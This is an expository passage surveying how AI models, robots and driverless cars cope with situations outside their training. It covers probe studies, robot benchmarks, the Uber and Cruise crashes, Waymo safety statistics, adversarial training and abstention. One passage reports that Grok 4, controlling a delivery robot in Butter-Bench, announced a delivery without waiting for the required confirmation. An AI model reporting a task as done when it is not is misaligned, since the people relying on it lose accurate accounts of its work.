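Both findings can be true because the network contains a map and can use it, as the probe and the editing experiments show, but doesn't use it reliably, as Vafa's tests show. In 94 pairs of routes that had failed the same-place test, the network had identified its position correctly after both routes and went wrong later, on the continuation. Beckmann and colleagues partly repaired this by artificially strengthening the signal for the correct position, which raised the score on the same-place test from 52% to 69% and the success rate on rides with frequent detours from 63% to 72%.

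The two methods agree on the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of its intersections, so its poor results on Vafa's tests seem to reflect a poor map. A simpler probe in the 2024 study identified the current intersection 91% of the time in this network too, so a high probe score may prove little by itself.

Training data had a similar effect on networks trained on Othello games. Vafa and colleagues applied their tests to two of Li's networks. The one trained on randomly generated games did well, while the one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise that different openings had led to the same board. Championship players avoid bad moves, so their games leave out most possible positions.

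### Orbits without gravity

The same group then tried its approach on physics. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of where a planet would be next were almost perfect. The question was whether it had found anything like Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between a planet and its sun as

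force = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers tested whether the network used forces to predict orbits by training it a little further on examples of the gravitational force. If it already used forces, it should have learned to predict them quickly and done so for new planets, but its predictions were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best described the predicted forces, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found Newton's law every time when it searched the predictions of a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

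Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute much of this to how Vafa's team set up the task. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring positions were as unrelated as the words "cup" and "Tuesday". The network never fully learned which positions were close together, so it couldn't calculate the distances it needed to work out gravity.

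Liu, Sanborn and their co-authors gave a network ordinary numbers instead, and added small errors to them in training so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. What it learned depended on how many of the planet's past positions it was given. With 100, it represented the length and width of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, much as Johannes Kepler had described orbits before Newton. With only two, it represented the force almost perfectly.

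Two positions are enough because of how motion works. If h is the short time between observations, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + h² × acceleration

The last term is the acceleration from the sun's gravity, which bends the planet's path. Without it, the planet would continue in a straight line. To predict where the planet goes next, a network given only two positions therefore has to compute something equivalent to the force, while one given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue the curve.

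This shows that the type of network Vafa's team used can learn Newton's force, at least for a single planet and sun. It also shows why good predictions don't guarantee that a network has learned it. The network that fitted ellipses predicted far-off positions more accurately, because small errors in a few observations hardly affect a curve fitted to 100. But if a passing star nudged the planet into a new orbit, the network given two positions would have the planet's new speed and direction after two observations. The network given 100 would still be fitting its ellipse mostly to the old orbit, and would probably go wrong much as the taxi network did after a detour.

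## How do robots and driverless cars cope with situations outside their training?

Robots and driverless cars usually cope with situations close to those in their training data, and often fail when something important differs. The difference can be a moved camera or a traffic light that is out, or a robot can cause it by making a mistake. For example, an arm that nudges a cup instead of gripping it has to continue from a scene that may never have appeared in its training data, much as the taxi network did after a forced turn.

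### From camera images to movements

Many of today's robots run on a vision-language-action model, a policy built on a multimodal model. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent one from the company Physical Intelligence. It controls a robot by repeating four steps:

1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply current pictures and a few from the preceding seconds. The software converts them into tokens.
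2. A large network processes these tokens together with the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction, such as "peel vegetables", plus the current sub-step, "pick up the peeler".
3. A smaller network, the action expert, starts from random movements and adjusts them in five rounds into a plan for the next 50 time steps. On most of the company's robots this is one second of movement.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 steps of the plan, and then the cycle starts again with new pictures.

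The random start helps when there are several good ways to do something. If half the people who demonstrated a task moved the arm to the left of a bottle and half to the right, the average of their movements would hit the bottle. Because the action expert starts from random movements, it can produce a path around one side.

The large network began as Gemma 3, a Google model that had learned from pictures and text. The robot can use what that model learned without needing a demonstration. For example, if someone asks for "an object I would use to eat soup", it can look for a spoon. But pictures and text contain little about how hard to grip a wet glass, so the robot has to learn most of that from recorded movements.

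Ai and colleagues explain that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on recordings of it will often copy that behaviour whatever the instruction. In their data, robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, so the researchers tested π0.7 by asking it to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin. It did this considerably better than the company's earlier models.

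### Changing the scene and the instruction

The most widely used test of such models is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which leading models succeed more than 90% of the time. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to notice, so a robot could pass by memorising movements.

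In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, it reached for the empty spot and grasped air. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", it still fetched the salad dressing. These are single episodes, but success rates also fell. When the researchers moved the objects, two of the three models failed every attempt at one group of tasks, and the third, π0.5, succeeded 38% of the time.

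Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one thing at a time and tested ten models. The table has three of them.

| Success rate after a change in | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
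| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |

Some of these changes were large, with the camera moving up to 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its original distance. A person steering the arm by video would find that awkward, but would still know which object was the bowl. The result in the last row is harder to excuse, because the objects stayed in place and only the arm's starting position changed.

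A wrist camera helped a lot. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without one scored only 16.8% after the external camera moved. The wrist camera moves with the hand, so its view of an object about to be gripped stays much the same wherever the external camera is.

Rewording the instruction did comparatively little harm, but this is weak evidence of a good command of language. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the tasks that involve picking up different objects. It did much worse on long tasks with several stages, so it hadn't ignored language entirely. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original object.

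This is a shortcut like the grass behind the cows. If each training scene comes with its own task, the model can predict the right movements from the scene alone. A robot that ignores the words can't be confused by new ones, so its steady score under rewording was a symptom of the problem. The model's multimodal base may well have been able to tell soup from sauce, but the robot training didn't require it to.

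More varied training reduced some of the weaknesses. After Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 runs with such variations, its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with a moved camera, but only from 22% to 30% with a changed starting pose.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a model that scores 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% across all the LIBERO-Plus changes, including 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose. Another, in *RoboSeed* (2026), goes from 96.8% to 80.0% without any extra training for the changes. But LIBERO-Plus has been public since 2025, and a newer simulated test still shows a large drop: in *X2Real* (2026), one model fell from 53.9% in familiar conditions to 34.3% in unfamiliar ones. (Simulator faults account for some recorded failures, as with the can that Zhou and colleagues saw fly out of its basket.)

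### Clutter, containers and hidden balls

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested five robot policies on simulated tasks based on what young children know about objects. The robot had to find things among clutter, under covers or inside drawers, pick up a hot pan by its handle, or stack blocks with the largest at the bottom. No policy succeeded more than 30% of the time on any task, and none ever retrieved an object from inside a container. The tasks were feasible, since a planning program given the position of everything completed every scene.

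When five or more other objects were near the target, the robots' success rate fell by more than half. Almost all of the drop came from robots approaching or gripping the wrong object.

In another task, two upside-down mugs drop onto a surface and one of them hides a ball. The robot sees the ball beforehand and has to lift the right mug. The best policies succeeded 0.3% of the time. A robot that had forgotten the ball and lifted a mug at random would be right about half the time, so these policies must mostly have failed to lift either mug. Their low score is therefore weak evidence that they forgot the ball or lack object permanence. Guru and colleagues also note that these policies can't properly use past observations.

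### Robots in real homes and workplaces

The largest recent test on real robots makes them look much less capable than company videos do. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 5,699 comparisons in September and October 2026 at 124 sites, including homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories. At each site, an evaluator made up a task using whatever objects were there. Two models then attempted it one after the other, and the evaluator didn't know which was which.

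The models succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks that evaluators had rated easy, and in 0.4% of attempts at the hardest. No model succeeded more than 13% of the time in any task category, such as stacking, opening things or handling cloth.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained the specialised robot models on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 other tasks, recorded with the same robot in the test location. π0.5 then succeeded 84% of the time with one type of arm and 94% with a two-armed robot. The gap is very large, but it doesn't measure the effect of the demonstrations alone because the tasks were different. Even with this kind of training, no model completed any of five tasks on a walking humanoid.

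Physical Intelligence's own tests were more encouraging. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data, and report that it usually followed sequences of three to six instructions. Nguyen and colleagues tested the older π0.5, so some of the difference may be due to improvements in the model. The company also chose its own tasks, whereas the people at each site chose the tasks in RoboColosseum.

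Reliable robots mostly work where people have arranged the surroundings for them. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, puts the reliability of warehouse robots that pick up and move goods above 99%. One company's laundry robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a success rate of 99.4%. For most other household jobs, Rivière and Denain found almost no evidence that a robot trained in one setting could work in another.

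### Language models at the controls

General models can also control robots without any robot training, and in RoboColosseum they did at least as well as the specialised ones. In 901 comparisons, the general model got further with the task 394 times and the specialised model 265 times. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra clearly outperformed the specialised models they faced, while Grok 4.7 did worse.

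In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra three camera views of a simulated two-armed robot and let it choose where each hand should go, one move at a time. Over 42 tasks, it beat all 40 public robot policies on the benchmark's leaderboard, including the best of them, DM0.5.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
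| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many stages | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

GPT-6 Astra could arrange blocks to form the largest possible number, which almost no robot policy managed, but it knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. GPT-6 Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring criteria, so the comparison isn't quite even.

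The system coped well with some changes that might have ruined a memorised movement. On eight scenes it had already solved, it succeeded in all eight with the camera pictures upside down and in six with them mirrored. After each move, the pictures showed where the hand had ended up, so the system could correct itself. Eight scenes is a small sample, however. The researchers also stopped their tests on real hardware because unsafe movements had damaged equipment. They thought the system had interpreted the tasks more reliably than it carried them out.

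In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot with a camera and a map, and asked them to help deliver butter in an office. The robot had no arms, so the tasks required little dexterity and the test could examine interpretation separately. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while three people steering the same robot through a web page averaged 95%.

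In one task, the user had left the place marked on the map, and the robot had to notice this and ask where they were. The people tested always did this, but none of the six models ever did. In another task, the robot had to wait for someone to confirm they had taken the butter. Grok 4 announced the delivery and headed back to its charger six seconds later.

The robot also drove down stairs. Telling the model that it was on wheels made it avoid stairs, so it had been missing a fact about its own body. On another occasion the model recognised the danger and moved closer to photograph the stairs as a warning, but it steered so badly that the robot went over the edge, which more knowledge wouldn't have prevented.

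Each model had only five tries per task, and all of them are now several generations old.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Driving requires less precision than handling objects, although a car's mistakes can kill people. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. This helps explain why driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities while household robots remain mostly in the laboratory.

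On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the decisions of the car's software in its 2019 report on the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
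| 5.2 | Other object | Standing still, not in the path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; collision likely |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Begins to slow down and sounds an alert |

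The sensors first detected the pedestrian when the car was more than 100 metres away, travelling at about 43 miles per hour. At that speed, it could have stopped within 30 metres. The perception failure was that the software kept changing its label for her. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and treated her as something that had only just appeared. A human driver who saw an unidentifiable shape moving steadily across the road would have slowed down.

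The software was also missing knowledge of the situation. Its designers had made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crossing.

After predicting a collision, the software delayed its response by one second. Uber had added this delay so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently, which is the same trade-off as raising a gun detector's threshold. Braking at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software detected the danger would have reduced the impact speed from 39 to roughly 17 miles per hour. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named this as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

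### A person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

An analysis that Cruise commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent and published in January 2024 found that the software had detected the collision but wrongly classified it as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side impact, which is sensible after a minor bump. If it had correctly identified a frontal impact, the car would have stayed where it was. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't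 keep track of them.

The first error was therefore in perception, but a person could have worked out where the woman was without seeing her legs. If someone was in front of the car a moment ago and has disappeared after a bump, she is probably under it. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would not have driven on without checking. The software had no step to infer this, much as the Marines' detector had no step to work out who was inside the box.

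### School buses and dead traffic lights

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation into Waymo, Google's sister company, after a video showed one of its driverless cars in Atlanta going around such a bus while children were getting off. The regulator said the car had first stopped and then moved on. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year, five of them after the company said it had updated its software. Waymo recalled the software in December, but more cases followed, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

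The early accounts don't establish whether the software misread the signals or misapplied the rule. The stop in Atlanta suggests that the car had at least registered an obstacle. Going around a stopped delivery van is usually right, but a child may run out from behind a school bus. If the software treated the bus as just another obstacle, it missed the purpose of the rule. Human drivers often pass school buses illegally too, although many presumably know they shouldn't.

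On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. Waymo said its cars are designed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and had passed through more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But it said the cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were slow.

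Requesting help at a single dead traffic light is reasonable, but a person who had passed three in a row would conclude that the power was out and not need to ask at the fourth. The cars' perception worked and, as far as Waymo's account goes, so did their prediction. But they had no information that a power cut explained all the dead lights. Waymo said that it would start supplying its cars with information about power cuts.

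### Crash rates per mile

Cases like these are weak evidence of how safe the cars are overall. To measure overall safety, researchers divide the number of crashes by the distance driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo did this for 56.7 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel. They took the human figures from police records for the same areas, left out motorways, and corrected for minor crashes that people never report. The driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

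The second figure is based on very few crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%. Waymo employees also wrote the study. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used successful insurance claims instead of police records, and found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Because both methods found a large reduction, it is hard to dismiss, at least for the cities and conditions where Waymo operates.

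The average driver is the right comparison for predicting what happens if driverless cars replace a typical mix of drivers, since that mix includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars without automatic brakes. Critics object to the comparison because those people make the average easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car.

Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion from distances like these. If people cause r deaths per mile, the chance that an equally dangerous car covers n miles without one is

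e^(−rn)

If there are r deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one falls below 5% when n is about 3 ÷ r. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, n is about 275 million miles, almost five times the distance in Kusano's study.

A car can be much safer on average and still fail where a person wouldn't, because the two make different mistakes. Suppose that human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 90 from inattention, drink or speeding and 10 from confusing situations. A driverless car that avoids 95% of the first kind but has twice as many of the second will have

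90 × 0.05 + 10 × 2 = 24.5

crashes, a reduction of about 75%. Yet 20 of the 24.5 will come from confusing situations, and an attentive person would have avoided at least half of those. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has published a reliable split of this kind.)

The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues that a good average safety record isn't enough, because it can hide a shift of risk onto particular people, such as children near schools. Crash rates are a poor way to detect such a shift early, because a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds to the miles driven but not to the number of crashes.

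## Which repairs have worked, and how far?

If a self-driving car passes a stopped school bus, its developer can add a rule about school buses or try to change the training so that the car handles unfamiliar situations better in general. The general repair is far more useful if it works, because nobody can list every situation in advance. It is also harder to test, because a situation stops being unfamiliar once systems have trained on it.

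### Broader training data

The most obvious general repair is to train on more varied pictures. Measuring its effect takes some care, because a better classifier is usually more accurate on both ordinary and odd pictures, and the gap in accuracy between them may be just as large.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, dealt with this by first finding out what ordinary accuracy predicts. They plotted the scores of 78 standard classifiers on ImageNet against their scores on a shifted test, and the points lay close to a line. A classifier's effective robustness is its distance above that line:

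effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy the line predicts

Suppose the line predicts 68% accuracy after the shift for a classifier that scores 80% on ImageNet, and 79% for one that scores 90%. A classifier that drops from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of +7 points. One that drops from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of −3 points, even though its accuracy after the shift is one point higher than the first classifier's.

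Of the 204 classifiers tested, 86 used a technique meant to improve robustness. Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, meaning unaltered photographs from a new source, and it helped only a little. The classifiers that stood out were 1 to 2 points above the trend line relating accuracy on the original test to accuracy on the new photographs. Another, trained on 300 million pictures, was slightly below it.

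OpenAI's CLIP made a much bigger difference a year later. It learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a banana". According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), CLIP closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted pictures. When the researchers then fitted it to ImageNet's own training pictures, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 percentage points, but its average accuracy on shifted pictures fell slightly. They weren't sure why, but the fitting may have taught it cues that work only in ImageNet's photographs.

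The captions mattered less than the variety of the pictures. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that models trained on captioned ImageNet pictures were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that CLIP models became much worse at recognising things in artistic renditions when renditions were removed from their training data. CLIP could therefore recognise a sketched banana largely because its training data included sketches.

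CLIP's developers warned that it tries to "circumvent the problem" of brittle generalisation by making every input familiar from training, and that this approach fails easily. They gave handwritten digits as an example. The training data contained almost none, and CLIP read only 88% of test digits correctly, fewer than a very simple program working on the raw pixels.

Still, circumventing the problem has worked well. ObjectNet, the test with household objects at odd angles, made leading classifiers of 2019 do 40–45% worse than on ImageNet. In the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), five recent image encoders scored 73–82% on it and 80–84% on ImageNet. (The comparison is rough, because ImageNet has far more categories to confuse.)

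Familiarity does not explain all of the progress. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested models on six invented distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. The best models did about as well as the best of 19 people on three of the distortions, and far better on the other three. But one large model that recognised 99.8% of undistorted pictures recognised only 24.6% when stickers covered parts of them. Training on stickered pictures raised this to 67.4%, so familiarity still makes a large difference.

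Leading models of autumn 2026 also lose accuracy when a task changes. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested them on visual puzzles such as jigsaws and paper folding. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the original puzzles and 80.6% on changed versions, while Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 71.3% to 48.7%. But none of the models had special training for the original puzzles, so the changed ones may simply be harder.

### Randomised simulators

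Engineers can deliberately vary the conditions a robot trains in. In domain randomisation, the simulator repeatedly draws new values for properties such as friction, mass, lighting and camera position during training. Suppose a trick scores 100 points in one version of the simulator and nothing in any other, while normal walking scores 60 in all of them. A robot trained only in that one version will learn the trick. With 20 versions, the trick averages only 5 points and walking still averages 60, so the robot will learn to walk.

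Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a detector only on simulated pictures with random, unrealistic textures. They reasoned that with enough variety in training, the real world would look to the detector like one more variation. The detector located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres.

*RoboSeek* (2025) reports some of the largest gains on a real robot.

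| Task | Without randomisation | With randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Barbecue | 20% | 70% |
| Pour milk | 50% | 90% |
| Scoop cereal | 40% | 75% |
| Pour food | 20% | 60% |

The benefit of varied training depends heavily on what the engineers vary. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Jin, Zhu and colleagues ran more than 10,000 trials on real robots and found that varying the table height and camera position helped more than varying textures and lighting. This fits the results on LIBERO-Plus, where moving the camera hurt performance far more than changing the background. In *AffordSim* (2026), π0.5 put a real banana on a plate in five of ten tries after training with full randomisation, but in only one of ten when the object positions had not been varied. Ten tries is a small sample, but the difference is consistent with the other results.

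Randomisation also has a drawback, because a policy that must work in every version can't be perfectly suited to any of them. *ARSTAG* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to grasp a screw. With the usual background, it succeeded 72.5% of the time after full randomisation and 87.5% of the time after training that never varied the background. When the background changed, the fully randomised policy succeeded 77.5% of the time, while the policy trained on a single background never succeeded.

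The method's main weakness is that it protects only against errors that differ between versions. Random masses wouldn't have stopped Sims's swimming creatures from twitching, because Euler's method adds energy whatever the mass. Real robots have run into the same limit. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) recounts that in 2018 varying the physics wasn't enough to get a four-legged robot walking. The engineers first had to build a better model of its motors, and then varied only what they still didn't know. The paper adds that engineers still choose the ranges mostly by trial and error.

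Training a robot on data that resembles its past failures seems to work better than training it on randomly varied data. *Fail2Progress* (2025) generates such data, though it can do so only after the robot has failed. The method reached an average success rate of 86%, compared with 48% for domain randomisation, and its lead grew with the number of objects.

### Training a simulator against the policy that exploits it

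A learned simulator makes it possible to search for the errors before a policy benefits from them. Dann and colleagues, who repeatedly correct the simulator for the policy it misjudges most, describe this as a game between the two:

minimise over simulators, maximise over policies: | true reward − simulated reward |

Checking every possible policy is infeasible, but they prove that solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem gives an upper limit on the largest misjudgement. In that problem, the policy is rewarded wherever the simulator's next-step prediction is wrong. A policy trained this way seeks out situations the simulator predicts wrongly, and the data it collects there is used in the next round of training.

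In one example, an agent had to cross a wall through a narrow gap where a strong wind blew downward. Random exploration rarely reached the gap, so the first simulator modeled the wind incorrectly. The method found the gap at once and concentrated its data collection there.

Dann and colleagues also tested the method on five simulated machines, from a pendulum to a running "cheetah", and it reduced prediction error in the regions that matter most (the critical regions) for all five. For the pendulum, error in the critical regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, while average error over all regions rose from 0.055 to 0.076. This is a good trade if policies exploit only the critical regions.

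In a separate experiment, policies trained entirely inside such simulators did well on all four tasks, while policies trained inside ordinary learned simulators failed on three.

These experiments used a simulator, MuJoCo, as the "real world", and the method used a million steps of experience there. Collecting that much experience on hardware would be expensive, and a policy rewarded for going where predictions fail would probably damage some robots. The method also can't find errors in MuJoCo, because it uses MuJoCo as the ground truth.

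### Adversarial training

The same kind of game, with an attacker in place of the policy, is the standard defence against adversarial examples. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put it in the form that most later work uses:

minimise over θ: the average over all training pictures of [ maximum over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, f the network, θ the network's adjustable numbers, and L a measure of how wrong its answer is. The attacker picks the change δ that makes the answer as wrong as possible without changing any pixel by more than a set limit. The network then learns from the altered picture with the correct label. In a common version, the attacker takes ten steps to find each change, so training takes about nine times as much computation.

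RobustBench, the most widely used leaderboard, measures accuracy under a fixed set of strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared RobustBench's entries with ordinary classifiers. The first column below is for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change allowed per pixel | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Most robust classifier, under attack | 75.3% | 62.1% |
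| The same classifier, unaltered pictures | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Best ordinary classifier, unaltered pictures | 99.5% | 91.0% |

Ordinary classifiers get almost nothing right under these attacks, so 75% and 62% are large gains. On ImageNet, ordinary accuracy is about 12 points lower, although part of that gap comes from comparing different network designs. The 30 ImageNet entries lost an average of 8.5 points compared with ordinary networks of the same design. The newest entry on the leaderboard is from 2024, so there may be better classifiers that it doesn't list.

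More computing power alone won't close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained many networks of different sizes and projected from the results that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. In a small experiment, people also scored about 90% on the attacked pictures. Some attacks had changed a picture so much that its original label no longer fit, so the classifier's "mistake" on it was reasonable.

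The limit on δ also determines which changes the training protects against. A change of 3% per pixel is barely visible, whereas a printed square or a patterned shirt changes hundreds of pixels completely, and a cardboard box hides the person altogether. A classifier can therefore score very well on the leaderboard and give no protection against disguises like the Marines'.

This training also doesn't make a classifier sort pictures the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might call a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time, but this is partly a result of the design.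 When two classifiers always disagree, each person's answer matches exactly one of them, so the pair must average 50%.

A better measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with a person's choice 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is much smaller than the one between 50% and about 85% that Reznik and colleagues emphasise.

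### Asking a general model what is odd

A detector for people has no label for a walking box. One remedy is to replace it with a general model and ask an open question, such as "Is anything unusual happening in this yard?" CLIP was a partial remedy because its users can type in new categories, but it can only choose from the categories they supply. A multimodal model that writes its own answers is not limited to a list.

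This removes one cause of the Marines' success, the missing category. The model might still not report the box, because looking for something odd means noticing a departure from the usual, and models have often missed extra legs on animals and differences between two panels. Those tests didn't use security footage, though. A direct test would show the somersaults, the box and the crisp bag to both a detector and a general model, and count each system's misses and false alarms.

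False alarms could be a serious problem, because odd things are far more common than guns. Suppose a general model checks a picture from each of 7,000 cameras once a minute and wrongly reports something unusual in one picture out of 100,000. It would check about 10 million pictures a day and raise about 100 false alerts, compared with seven for the gun detector in the earlier example. At a tenth of a cent per picture, it would also cost about $10,000 a day.

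A cheaper arrangement keeps the detector and sends only its alerts to the general model to check. This might well have stopped the Kenwood alert, since the model could take into account the boys sitting around after practice. It would not help with the box, because the detector would never pass it on. To catch the box, something other than the person detector has to select pictures for the model to check, such as a program that picks out anything that moves.

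### Declining unfamiliar cases

A system can also abstain, giving no answer when its confidence is low and leaving the case to someone else. If a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 pictures wrong, and most of those errors are among the pictures it is least confident about, it can avoid most of its errors by abstaining on those pictures.

| Share of pictures declined | Pictures answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
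|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 10% | 900 | 60 | 6.7% |
| 20% | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| 50% | 500 | 15 | 3% |

Declining the first 100 pictures avoids 40 errors, and declining the next 100 avoids only 20. Raising the share declined from 20% to 50% means declining 300 more pictures to avoid 25 more errors. The last 15 errors are in the half of the pictures where the classifier is most confident, so it can avoid them only by declining most of the pictures.

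Abstaining lowers the error rate only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. If the 100 errors were spread evenly across confidence levels, declining half of the 1,000 pictures would leave 50 errors in 500 answers, and the error rate would still be 10%. The software reportedly gave the Kenwood alert 90% confidence, which would have passed any sensible threshold for abstaining. A person detector that gives a moving box a score of 0.08 is in effect confident that no person is there.

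People can be quite good at recognizing when they don't know something. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports an experiment in which five people sorted photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds and could answer "I don't know". They were right about 53.7% of all the pictures and 69.7% of those they answered, which implies that they declined about 23%. After seeing one example of each breed, they declined only about 4%, and their overall accuracy rose to 75.7%. Almost all of the gain came from pictures they had been unsure about. CLIP got 93.5% right but had no option to decline.

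### Human reviewers and remote staff

When a system abstains, people handle the difficult cases, so abstention helps only if they get those cases right. One condition is that their mistakes differ from the machine's. Li and colleagues measured how often people and models got the same distorted pictures wrong, on a scale from 0 (no more overlap than chance) to 1 (exactly the same errors). Scores ranged from 0 to 0.4 across models.

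Suppose a model and a reviewer are each wrong about 10% of pictures. At 0, both are wrong about 1% of the pictures, so the reviewer catches nine tenths of the model's errors. At 0.4, both are wrong about 4.6%, and the reviewer catches only a little over half. A model that becomes more human-like in its mistakes is therefore harder for people to check, even if it makes no more of them. (The sum assumes that the reviewer hasn't seen the model's answer. Someone who has just read "gun, 90%" may be less independent.)

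Reviewers also need to know what they are looking for. When the five people in the breed experiment had seen no examples, their majority vote raised accuracy only from 53.7% to 57.0%. After they had seen two examples of each breed, the vote raised accuracy from 75.7% to 85.0%. A school district would probably gain more from showing its staff a few pictures of real pistols and past false alarms than from sending alerts to more untrained people.

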